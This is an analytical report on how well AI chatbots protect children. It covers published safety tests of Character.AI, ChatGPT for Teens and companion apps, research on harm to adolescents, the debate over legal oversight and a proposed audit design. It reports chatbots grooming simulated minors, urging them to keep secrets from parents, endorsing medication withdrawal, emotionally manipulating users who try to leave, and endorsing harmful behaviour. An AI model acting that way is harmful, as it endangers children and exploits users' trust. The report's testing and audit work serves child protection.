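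Testers logged 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours, about one every five minutes. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or self-harm, 58 as mental health risks and 44 as racism or hate speech. Several characters told a child to hide a romantic relationship from their parents.

An average child might not have encountered harm this often, because the researchers sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves and dropped the duller characters after the first round. But Character.AI had both a declared age and a statement in the chat identifying the user as a minor, so its teen safeguards should have applied. The test is therefore strong evidence that the separate model for teenagers, which had been in use for months, was inadequate. The company confirmed that users had created two celebrity characters named in the findings and said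 it had removed them, according to Mashable, but removing them did not change the model that had produced the replies.

### ChatGPT and its rivals in 2025

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls. The group's *Fake friend* (2025) used three 13-year-old personas, whose conversations covered mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. Researchers talked to ChatGPT for up to two hours, using 20 set prompts for each persona, and then repeated the prompts on a larger scale. They classed 638 of 1,200 responses, or 53%, as harmful, and 47% of those led to a follow-up that encouraged further harm, according to Education Week (2025).

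Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of these conversations. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that they found ChatGPT typically warned against a risky activity but then gave detailed plans for it. Many prompts asked for harmful material outright, so the 53% figure measures how easily a determined teenager could get such material and is weak evidence of what a typical teenager would encounter.

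OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A month later Common Sense Media (2025) called the new safety features "meaningful progress" but still rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers. In November the group tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that all four had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but often failed to recognise other conditions. It rated the use of these chatbots for mental health support "Unacceptable".

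General assistants did much better than companion products in a study by paediatricians. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 25 chatbots, each with three simulated adolescents: one with suicidal thoughts, one who had experienced sexual assault and one using drugs. Two paediatricians scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged 83% of the general assistants' responses appropriate, compared with 22% of the companions'. The assistants referred the adolescent to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations and the companions in 11%. One conversation per chatbot for each scenario is too few to rank individual products, but a gap this large between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

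### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

The best test of a company's fix is of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already run a full set of tests on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. The institute confirmed that its accounts had the new mode, then sent the same prompts again from the same kinds of accounts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s.

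Some protections held up. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and it encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before. But *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an account from inside the institute, reports that other results got worse. When clinical reviewers had judged that a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT gave a hotline in 33% of its replies before the new mode arrived and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

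The institute also reports that, after the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute's reviewers thought it should make. ChatGPT left out a hotline in 77% of the responses that called for a crisis resource, so the institute must have counted other kinds of referral as adequate in the one-in-four figure.

Teen mode may not have caused the decline. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, and the institute doesn't appear to have kept any teenagers' accounts in the old mode for comparison. Tom Siegel, the institute's director, told NPR that answers in crisis situations had become shorter and better in substance, and shorter answers have less room for a phone number. Even so, parents did not get the promised "stronger built-in safety protections" on these two measures.

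OpenAI disputed much of the assessment. The table lists the institute's findings alongside OpenAI's replies, as reported in Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026) and NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

| The institute's finding | OpenAI's reply | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts to parents from more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even after up to an hour of talk about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Linking takes several hours to activate, and much of the testing came too early | Why several accounts that had been linked for longer also produced no alert |
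| About 1,000 prompts over a week, sent from adult accounts but suggesting a teenage user, did not trigger teen mode | Age prediction can take up to two weeks; users get some extra protection meanwhile | Whether the accounts would have switched in the second week |
| ChatGPT named a hotline less often | Larger-scale data show more hotline resources displayed to under-18s | Whether displays rose faster than the number of teenagers who needed them |
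| Teenagers could leave Study Mode during hours set by a parent | This flexibility is intentional | Whether parents understand that the setting is not a lock |

The dispute about alerts matters most, because a parent may rely on them in an emergency. The testers received four alerts, all from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute inferred that alerts depend on a teenager's accumulated history and not on how serious a message is. But those accounts had also had plenty of time to finish linking, so the four alerts fit OpenAI's explanation equally well. The longer-linked accounts that produced no alerts are better evidence for the institute. Repeating the test a few days after linking would help settle the dispute.

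Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account during a crisis may get no alerts for the first few hours. According to Fowler, OpenAI disclosed this delay only after the tests.

The two sides' hotline figures are compatible. The number of hotline displays can rise because more teenagers are using ChatGPT, OpenAI recognises more of them as minors, or more of them mention a crisis. The institute held its prompts constant, so its figures are better evidence of how ChatGPT responds to a given message, but OpenAI's data cover real users.

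ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. This would be more worrying if the rating had been favourable. The group also campaigns for stricter rules on chatbots, which could bias it the other way, but it does not condemn every product. Its *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Claude as a "Moderate" risk and Grok as "Unacceptable".

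### Teen-safety instructions on 18 chatbots

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment, testing 18 chatbots with and without a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The prompt, based on OpenAI's published principles for under-18s, said the user was aged 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first, avoid romance and emotional dependence, and encourage the user to seek help from other people.

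Twelve clinicians helped design the study, including its 106 scenarios. The researchers expanded these into 983 versions by varying the teenager's behavior, such as whether they accepted help. One language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another graded the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria. The study covered 32,555 conversations.

| Type of failure | No added prompt | Teen-safety prompt |
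|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Not responding properly to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not responding properly to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so these percentages are higher than the chance of failure in a single conversation.

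The prompt greatly reduced behaviour that it explicitly discouraged, such as romance. It did not help chatbots respond to indirect signs of suicide risk, which they first have to recognise. Many of the improved replies were only partly adequate. On emotional dependence, the share of replies that partly met the standard rose from 42% to 67%.

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) found a similar weakness in an earlier test of ten therapy and companion bots. Simulated teenagers proposed six bad ideas to the bots, which endorsed them almost a third of the time. All ten bots reacted at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a girl who referred to suicide indirectly. A safeguard that works in a demonstration with explicit messages may therefore miss a teenager who is reluctant to say what is wrong.

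When the simulated teenager pushed back after a refusal, the chatbots' failure rates on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points without the prompt and by 4 to 10 points with it.

Mock and colleagues checked the automated grader against clinicians on 30 conversations. The grader matched the clinicians 91% of the time when at least two of them agreed, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. Agreement on the quality of the replies was 0.66, where 1 is perfect, based on only 58 cases. The exact failure rates are therefore rather uncertain. The differences between the two conditions are more reliable, because the same grader scored both.

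The researchers also reached the chatbots through developer interfaces rather than the consumer apps, so the results don't reflect OpenAI's age prediction, classifiers or parental alerts. The study therefore tests only one part of a teen mode. Without the prompt, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company's choice of model may therefore matter at least as much as the instructions it adds.

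### Character.AI after the ban

Outsiders can't simply repeat the ParentsTogether test, because Character.AI no longer allows open-ended chat on accounts it recognises as belonging to minors. Tests published since the ban have mostly examined what is still available to adults and to children the company mistakes for adults.

In January 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* reported on conversations with five of the most-used generic "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on the site. It found that the safeguards weakened as conversations went on, and that two characters eventually supported a user in coming off antidepressants and supplied personalised plans. One of them also encouraged the user to disregard a doctor's advice. Five conversations are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the problem persisted after the ban. In March, Futurism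 found that characters romanticising mass murderers were still freely available on the site.

In October, a reporter tried to get Character.AI's chatbots to encourage starvation and self-harm but could not (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Kentucky's attorney general had just released previously redacted parts of a complaint alleging that the chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves in 2025.

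This is a little evidence that the product had improved, since the company had added crisis tools after 2024 and could have changed its models since the alleged conversations. But Oberoi doesn't say how many characters or prompts the test covered, or whether the account belonged to an adult. The result also can't establish whether the allegations about 2025 are true, because a chatbot may give one user a harmful reply and the next a harmless one, and the model may have changed by October 2026.

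### Why a failure tells us more than a pass

One harmful reply to a 13-year-old's account disproves a claim that a chatbot never gives such replies to children, but a harmless reply doesn't prove the claim. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 200, a reporter who tests ten conversations will probably miss it, yet on a platform with millions of daily users it could affect thousands of people a day.

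Test results also depend on how testers define a pass. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated 20-turn conversations and rated each one "Green" if the grader found no harmful behaviour. It cautions in its rubric that "Green" does not necessarily mean adequate support in a crisis. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever a teenager mentioned self-harm could still get that rating.

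Reported failures also need checking. A test can show that a safeguard failed only if the safeguard was supposed to be working at the time, so OpenAI's point about linking accounts is serious. Scorers can also be too strict, since a chatbot that does not name a hotline in every sad conversation may be responding appropriately. Publishing the prompts and replies lets readers check the scoring, as ParentsTogether Action did with its transcripts. Mock and colleagues published their rubric and methods but withheld the full conversations because some contained dangerous requests.

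None of these tests shows how often children encounter harm. Estimating that would require a representative sample of real conversations, which the companies hold. A regulator or an auditor with inside access can obtain information that outside testers cannot. Australia's eSafety, for example, used legal notices to question four AI companion companies and found that none had robust age checks. Character.AI later introduced age assurance in Australia and removed chat for under-18s there.

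Test prompts may also differ from what children write. Clinicians judged the simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* mostly or very realistic, but no actual teenagers checked them. The tests are short, and even a two-hour conversation can't reproduce months of nightly use.

Test results can also go out of date quickly, because a company can change its model or filters overnight. The Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's parental controls in November 2025 and found weak age assurance and slow enforcement. TechRepublic pointed out that those results do not show how ChatGPT for Teens performs. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, a 2026 paper on companion chatbots, argues that companies should have to show consistent results in repeated tests and after major updates.

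### Evidence on harm to children

All of these tests measure text, and adult researchers or computer programs played the children, so the replies couldn't harm or help any real child. It is reasonable to think that telling a depressed 13-year-old how to hide a change in medication is dangerous, and a company shouldn't wait for an injury before preventing it. But a failure rate of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of children are harmed, and halving the rate wouldn't necessarily halve the harm.

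There is much less research on children themselves. A September 2026 review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues), found links between AI use and depression, anxiety, eating disorder risk and suicidality, but most of the studies surveyed people only once and so can't separate cause from effect. The reviewers concluded that current evidence does not point to chatbots directly causing suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

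One study that followed Chinese adolescents over time found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. This suggests that distress often comes first, though a single study of general AI use can't rule out serious harm to a small number of vulnerable teenagers. The reason for using AI also seems to matter. Studies, mostly of young adults, have linked using AI for emotional support or companionship with poorer mental health, but have generally not found that link when people use it for learning.

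Nagata and colleagues also describe a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure is alarmingly high and hard to reconcile with Common Sense Media's survey of March 2026, in which only 17% of young chatbot users had seen anything unsuitable at all. The two surveys covered different age groups and asked different questions, and some respondents may have counted a clumsy reply, or one they had provoked, as encouragement. Still, even a small fraction of 14.7% of American adolescents would be a great many children.

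In June 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* described as "unknown" the full effects on people, especially children, of turning to AI in place of human connection. Studying a safeguard's effects would require data on teenagers' wellbeing before and after it took effect, along with a similar group it did not affect. Character.AI's ban offered an opportunity for such a study, because many teenagers lost access to open-ended chat within a few weeks. No study appears to have measured whether they slept better, felt lonelier or moved to another chatbot. Researchers who studied young people's use of the platform argue in Child Magazines' *How do teens really use AI companions?* that the ban ended a good deal of creative and playful activity, so a full study would also need to measure what teenagers lost.

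## The argument that voluntary measures are not enough

Critics of voluntary measures rarely deny that they help. Common Sense Media called OpenAI's first parental controls meaningful progress and went on campaigning for legal standards. The critics' argument is that these measures leave gaps that companies have little reason, or no power, to close by themselves. Advocacy groups, attorneys general, legislators and researchers have defended different parts of it, which fit together as five premises:

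1. Some of what holds a user's attention can also harm a child, so safety costs an operator revenue.
2. Parents and regulators cannot check what an operator tells them about its safeguards.
3. Operators add safeguards only after a child has come to harm and the public has heard about it.
4. An operator that adopts a safeguard freely can drop it freely.
5. A safeguard binds only the operator that adopts it, and children can move to a laxer one.

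The critics conclude that children need external oversight.

### Premise 1: incentives

Steve Padilla, the state senator behind both SB 243 and Adam's Law, says companion chatbots are designed to hold young people's attention "at the expense of their real-world relationships", in a statement quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026). In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers asking them to keep decisions about model safety separate from efforts to raise revenue, and to judge managers on safety as well as growth, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2026) analysis of a parallel bill.

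There is fairly good evidence that harmful features hold users' attention. The Assembly committee cites a study in *Science* in which chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often, on average, than people did, yet users came to trust such chatbots more. Julian De Freitas, a professor at Harvard Business School, analysed 1,200 goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI. In 37.4% of the replies, the chatbot used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. A follow-up study found that these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). The typical effect was smaller, and a few more messages do not necessarily bring in more revenue.

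Small developers were frank with the Bureau about their motives. Minh Luong, who built the platform OpenCharacter, said "all the incentives are there" to make people spend more time on an app. Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI alone from Paris, built a system that emails users who have been inactive for several days. One sample message read "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Larger companies have used similar methods. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes emails from new characters meant to draw users further into the site.

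Character.AI ended chat for teenagers altogether when no law required it to, but this does not refute the argument. The premise is only that safety costs revenue, and a company may accept that loss if carrying on looks more expensive. By October 2025 Character.AI faced several lawsuits and a federal inquiry, so its decision is little evidence of what an operator would do without them.

A better objection is that more attention does not always bring more revenue. Character.AI's computing bill was about twice its best monthly revenue, so an extra hour of chat with someone who never paid probably added to its losses. Users' attachment helps such a company only if it leads them to subscribe or look at advertisements. The premise fits best when a company sells the relationship itself. HereHaven, another small app, gives paying users longer replies and more personas, while Seewa AI limits non-paying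 users to ten messages a day. The premise fits less well for a general assistant that people buy for work, whose maker may gain more from the trust of parents and schools than from the hours a lonely teenager spends chatting.

### Premise 2: verification

Many parents do not know that their teenagers use AI chatbots, so they do not know there is anything to check. Torney (2025), of Common Sense Media, told a US Senate committee that about seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots but only 37% of their parents knew. Awareness may have improved since. In March 2026, 56% of children aged 9 to 17 told Common Sense Media that a parent had talked to them about using AI safely.

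Even attentive parents have to trust much of what a company tells them about its app. Seewa AI told its users that "All conversations are encrypted", but Campo admitted to the Bureau that he could read every one. Users could not have discovered this by chatting with the app. The attorneys general therefore asked developers for independent audits that state and federal regulators could review. They also wanted academics and civil society groups to be able to test systems before release and publish the results without the company's approval.

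However, outsiders can and do test the products, and their results have embarrassed several companies. They have also tested lesser-known apps. *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, by korabench, describes opening 11 apps and using them as a child would. One app told a tester posing as a lonely 10-year-old, "No judging, no leaving, ever. Secret's safe with me," a reply that parents can judge without access to the company's servers.

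The objection holds for what a chatbot says, but not for most of what the company does behind it. On 16 October 2025 Australia's regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI asking how they had protected children between July and September, according to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The answers showed that Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to trust and safety or moderation, and that neither monitored all the relevant text, image and video models behind its service for unlawful or harmful material. A tester posing as a teenager might have found a bad reply on either app, but would not have learned that the company had no dedicated safety or moderation staff.

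The four companies had to answer eSafety's notices, which are enforceable by civil penalties. But eSafety relied on what the companies told it, and it published its findings in March 2026, about six months after the period they covered. The power to demand answers narrows the gap in oversight, but it does not let a regulator inspect the system as an auditor could.

### Premise 3: timing

Bloomberg Government reported that Meetali Jain called Character.AI's age limit a classic move by an industry that launches products worldwide and then makes "minimal product changes after harming scores of young people". She thought the product should have launched with an age limit. In BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, social media expert Matt Navarra described an industry moving "from permissionless innovation to post-crisis regulation".

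Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta each acted after a lawsuit or questions from the press, which mostly supports this argument. The Assembly committee lists measures by six companies as responses to "lawsuits and growing concerns", although it names a lawsuit only for Character.AI and OpenAI. There are exceptions, such as the off switch Google gave parents when it opened Gemini to younger children.

Laws often come even later than voluntary measures. On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm. He feared it could lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced that it would ban open-ended chat for minors, going further on this point than the governor had been willing to go.

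Audits take even longer. Under the April 2026 version of the bill that became Adam's Law, the attorney general had until 1 January 2028 to write the audit rules, and operators then had 180 days to submit to an audit. The first audit could have come as late as mid-2028, more than three and a half years after Garcia sued.

Lateness is therefore a poor reason to prefer legislation in general, but a law can deal with the next product before it causes harm. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who founded a children's digital rights charity, told the Bureau that chatbots should meet safety rules before they reach users, "just like toys, cars, food and medicines". The April bill went some way towards this by requiring an annual assessment of foreseeable risks to children, which would make operators look for harms before families reported them. A statute that only listed the harms in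 existing lawsuits would come too late for new ones.

### Premise 4: durability

The attorneys general in Character.AI's bankruptcy case defend this premise most directly, and the announced sale supports their argument because its known terms leave the buyer free to end the ban. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company warned users that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer came forward.

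An operator can also relax a safeguard without a change of ownership. According to Sherwood News, Character.AI gave some of its young "power users" a grace period of some weeks from its ban on open-ended chats, during which they could still have hour-long ones. The company wanted to "help minimize disruption", and a gradual ending may well have been kinder to teenagers who had grown attached to a character. But these heavy users were also among the people the ban was most clearly meant to protect, and the company alone decided which of them could continue.

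Consumer law can help enforce a company's voluntary commitments if the company keeps advertising a safeguard it has dropped, but a company that honestly announces the change faces much less legal risk.

A deception claim also depends on someone noticing the broken promise. If an operator loosens a filter, users may see only that the characters have become livelier, so the weakness described in premise 2 also limits this remedy. A company can also reduce its exposure to such claims by promising less, so relying on them alone rewards operators that publish less. OpenAI's detailed rules for teenagers give a consumer-protection agency much more to compare with ChatGPT's behaviour than a vague commitment to "high standards" would.

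So far, though, companies have kept prominent safeguards more reliably than the premise might suggest. Character.AI appears to have kept its ban for a year, through a change of chief executive and nearly two months of bankruptcy. The premise is that companies are free to drop their safeguards, and there is little evidence yet on how often they do.

### Premise 5: coverage, and where teenagers went

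When Character.AI announced its ban, Navarra said teenagers might move to less safe alternatives. Jain later described smaller companies' pursuit of Character.AI's former users as "a race to the bottom".

The Bureau found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives after the ban, and small companies advertising to them there. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said, "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were "16 to 25, give or take". Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed did not ask for verifiable proof of age.

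It is much harder to say how many teenagers moved. Luong said OpenCharacter's users came "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities and eventually numbered 100,000. He thought they were fairly young, but the platform didn't collect ages. The Bureau doesn't say when they arrived, so some may have come before the ban. Seewa AI, launched in March 2026, had nearly 400 users. Even if all of them had been teenagers from Character.AI, they would be a negligible share of the roughly 2 million accounts there that declared an age under 18.

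Academic studies of Reddit show that people move between platforms, but not how many moved because of the ban. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) includes discussion of leaving Character.AI in one of its main themes, along with tools that users built to help others migrate. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) collected posts on teenagers' overreliance on chatbots. Of these, 2,254 came from Character.AI's main forum, 545 from ChatGPT's, 329 from Janitor AI's, 192 from Replika's and 39 from a forum called CharacterAIrunaways. These counts partly reflect how busy each forum is, so they do not show which apps teenagers use most.

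Adults also had reasons to leave Character.AI. 404 Media reported that the company had added advertisements, new filters and intrusive age checks, and had replaced models that users liked. A rise in a rival's traffic would therefore not prove that teenagers had moved there.

National surveys do not show whether teenagers left Character.AI after the ban, or where they went. Pew Research Center (2025) measured teenagers' use of Character.AI just before the ban, which makes its survey a useful baseline. Common Sense Media surveyed children after the ban, in March 2026, and 40% named ChatGPT as the AI they used most. But the survey gave only general assistants as examples of chatbots, so it was poorly suited to detecting teenagers who had switched to small companion apps. Repeating the Pew question would show whether teenagers had left Character.AI. Finding out where they went would require following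 the same teenagers over time.

Some children may have stayed on Character.AI despite its ban. ParentsTogether, a parents' advocacy group, warns that very few safety measures protect a child whom the platform treats as an adult. Other children may have stopped using AI companions, which would count as a success for the ban.

Even if no child switched platforms after Character.AI's ban, many were already using a competitor that the ban could not cover. Qustodio, a maker of parental-control software, found that 1.9% of the Australian children it monitored in 2025 used a companion app called PolyBuzz and 1.3% used Character.AI, according to Scoop's *Australian Children Spent More Than Two Hours A Day On TikTok*. Families who buy such software are not typical, but the figures mostly predate the ban, which applied for only the last few weeks of that year. Children were probably no safer on the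 competitor. Common Sense Media rates all the popular companion platforms that Robb lists "Unacceptable" for under-18s.

A careful company can influence others by example. Character.AI said it hoped to set a precedent, and Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters two months after Character.AI's ban took effect, though Meta had its own reasons to act. Small developers had a commercial reason not to follow. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, told the Bureau that stronger age checks would only drive users away.

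Legal pressure has reached companies that the example of other firms did not. After receiving eSafety's notices, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, Nomi promised further age checks and Chai ended free access to its companions, which would keep out only children who cannot pay. The effect of the notices is hard to separate from that of new Australian codes, which had recently come into force and carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaching a direction to comply. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Chinese rule that took effect in July 2026 forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their companion apps. The rule covered three large competitors at once, but it left adults grieving for their companions.

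Binding rules also have gaps. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research firm Graphika, told the Bureau, "You can't legislate demand out of people's habits", and said that some users were teaching one another to build chatbots without safeguards. Strict rules that reach only the largest operators could send teenagers to the same fringe apps that a voluntary ban would. A law's wider coverage depends on whether someone enforces it against one-person companies.

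### From five premises to a remedy

With these qualifications, the premises together show that voluntary measures leave a gap in child protection. Justifying an alternative also requires showing that it would protect children better without unacceptable drawbacks. ITIF doubts that many current proposals would do so. It warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork, and it prefers transparency, parental controls, targeted safeguards and industry standards.

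People who want external oversight also disagree about its form. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego opposed the California bill because it did not go far enough. Consumer Attorneys of California objected more narrowly that an operator would have to reduce only the harms it had identified in its own risk assessment. The standard would be mandatory, but the company would still judge which harms it covered.

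People disagree partly because the argument's premises support different remedies. An audit would show parents whether a filter works, but the company could still switch the filter off afterward. A law requiring the filter would prohibit that, but without an audit a breach might go unnoticed. Neither remedy does much to change the company's incentives unless a breach costs it more than it earns.

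Penalties or liability could change that calculation. Under the California bill's maximum penalty for negligence, a violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million, more than nine months of Character.AI's revenue at its peak. The threat is weaker against a company with little to lose, such as Seewa AI, which was earning about $100 a month.

One way to see which premises require a law is to imagine an operator that binds itself by contract. Suppose it signs a five-year agreement with an outside auditor, who has full access to the system, tests each new model before release and may publish the results. The operator also promises to keep its ban on chat for minors and to require any buyer of the company to take on the agreement.

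| Premise | Remedy it points to | Does it still hold for this operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Penalties or liability | Largely, unless a breach of the contract is expensive |
| Verification | Independent audits | No, if the auditor is competent and free to publish |
| Timing | Checks before release | Less than before, since the auditor may catch a fault first |
| Durability | Binding rules | Not while the contract lasts and someone will enforce it |
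| Coverage | Binding rules for every operator | Yes |

Even this much would require a carefully drafted contract. A promise to undergo audits would provide verification but leave the operator free to drop the ban, so the contract must also require the operator to keep the safeguard. An auditor may be reluctant to sue a client, and the two could agree to end the contract early. Giving a children's charity the right to enforce the contract and veto changes would help with both problems. Bankruptcy would remain a risk, because a company in Chapter 11 can, with the judge's approval, reject a contract under which both sides still have duties. The auditor could then usually claim money but not force the company to keep the safeguard.

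The ban would also become binding once the operator signed. Most of the critics' argument is against promises that nobody can check or enforce, and a private contract can in principle meet that objection. But a contract can't bind operators that decline to sign, so the case for legislation over private contracts rests mainly on the children who use those operators' platforms. Nobody has counted how many of these children came from Character.AI, but the Australian figures suggest that many were already on those platforms before the ban.

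## What an independent audit is and what it can show

Whether a contract or a law requires it, an audit helps children only if the auditor can see how the chatbot really behaves and is free to report any problems. Investors rely on outside accountants to check figures they cannot check themselves. Chatbots are harder to audit than accounts because they respond differently from one conversation to the next and their makers keep changing them.

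### Five elements of an audit

An independent audit needs a written standard precise enough that two auditors would usually agree on whether the product meets it. The auditor should have access to things an ordinary user cannot see, such as incident records, safety filters and data on real conversations, and should not need the company's approval for the conclusions.

An examination can meet all these conditions and still do little to protect children if the company keeps the findings to itself. A useful audit therefore also produces a report that someone outside the company can read, and an unfavourable report has a consequence, such as a deadline for fixing the problems, a fine or a ban on offering the chatbot to minors.

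Other kinds of check lack at least one of these elements. In red-teaming, for example, people try to make a chatbot misbehave, often as contractors for the company that makes it.

| Kind of check | Standard | Access | Independence | Report | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own testing | The company's | Full | None | Whatever the company publishes | Up to the company |
| Red-teaming by contractors | Usually the company's brief | Often good | Limited, since the company directs the work | Usually for the company only | Up to the company |
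| Advisory council | Usually none | Whatever the company shows it | Partial, since the company picks the members | Advice, often private | None |
| Certification badge | The certifier's | Varies | Often weak, since the company pays | Often just the badge | Loss of the badge |
| Outsider's test | The tester's | An ordinary user's | Usually strong | Usually public | Bad publicity |
| Useful independent audit | Fixed in advance | Inside the company | Protected by rules | Open to a regulator or the public | Set by law or contract |

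A good red team may find more serious faults than an auditor would, because it spends all its time looking for them. But the company usually decides what the team looks for and what happens to the results, so parents can't conclude anything from a lack of reported faults. A certification badge can stay on a website after the checks behind it have stopped, as the FTC's case against TRUSTe suggests.

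Auditors' access also varies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for companies that develop the most advanced AI. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks testing several versions of a system, with its safety filters on and off, but largely trusts what the company says about its practices. At the next level, the auditor spends months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and confirming that the tested model is the one the public uses. This should reveal cherry-picked test results and gaps between policy and practice, but not a sophisticated fraud. The two highest levels, which aim to detect deliberate deception, were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared.

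A child-safety audit probably needs the months-long version, because many of the important questions are about what staff do after a warning. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that this version would cost $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for the shorter one. The developer of a one-person app such as Seewa AI could not afford either.

### Auditing a chatbot's child safety

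Suppose a company lets 13-to-17-year-olds use its chatbot. The standard forbids romantic role-play with them and requires the chatbot to tell a child in crisis where to get help.

The auditor might begin by comparing the company's risk assessment with complaints, published tests and the company's incident records. An assessment that doesn't mention dependence is incomplete if parents have complained that their children can't stop using the chatbot. An auditor should also ask for data on how common the risks are and whether safeguards work, which Eurochild, a European network of children's rights organisations, found missing from large online platforms' risk assessments.

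The auditor next tests the age checks. To measure how often the company mistakes a child for an adult, the auditor needs users whose ages are known from another source. With parents' consent, it could recruit several hundred teenagers, let them use the chatbot normally for a few weeks and then see how the company had classified each account. A system that infers age from behaviour may need that long to classify a user. The auditor should report error rates by age and sex as well as overall.

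To test the conversations themselves, the auditor could set up accounts for simulated users aged 13, 15 and 17, with an adult account for comparison. A language model can play the child over hundreds of messages and several days, returning to a subject after the chatbot has refused to discuss it. Software then grades the chatbot's replies, and clinicians check a sample of the grades. Outsiders already run tests like this, but an auditor with inside access can also switch off a filter to find out which safeguard blocked a harmful reply. If the chatbot's model produced the reply and only the filter caught it, the filter was the only safeguard that worked.

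To find out how often real children encounter a failure, the auditor also needs a sample of real conversations, which are among the most private records a company holds about a child. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, the ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped, would have had auditors use test accounts and "deidentified and aggregated evidence" instead of children's actual messages. The *SAFE KIDS Act*, which U.S. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, takes almost the same approach.

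This rule keeps strangers from reading children's chats, but it could leave the auditor relying on statistics that the company compiled. As a compromise, the auditor could choose conversations at random and have software on the company's servers remove names and grade the conversations. A few vetted reviewers could then check a small number of redacted conversations on site, and the auditor would take away only the counts. A child's story can identify them even without a name, but this privacy risk seems worth taking because the other stages can't measure how common failures are. However, neither text clearly allows anyone to read even redacted chats.

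The auditor could examine how the company handles incidents by picking 50 serious cases and tracing each one from the first warning, checking when the system flagged the conversation, how long a reviewer took, and whether the parent got an alert. The company's records won't include incidents that nobody recorded, so the auditor should also submit test complaints and track what happens to them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes a precedent under an earlier German law, when testers sent platforms large numbers of notices about content and watched how the platforms responded.

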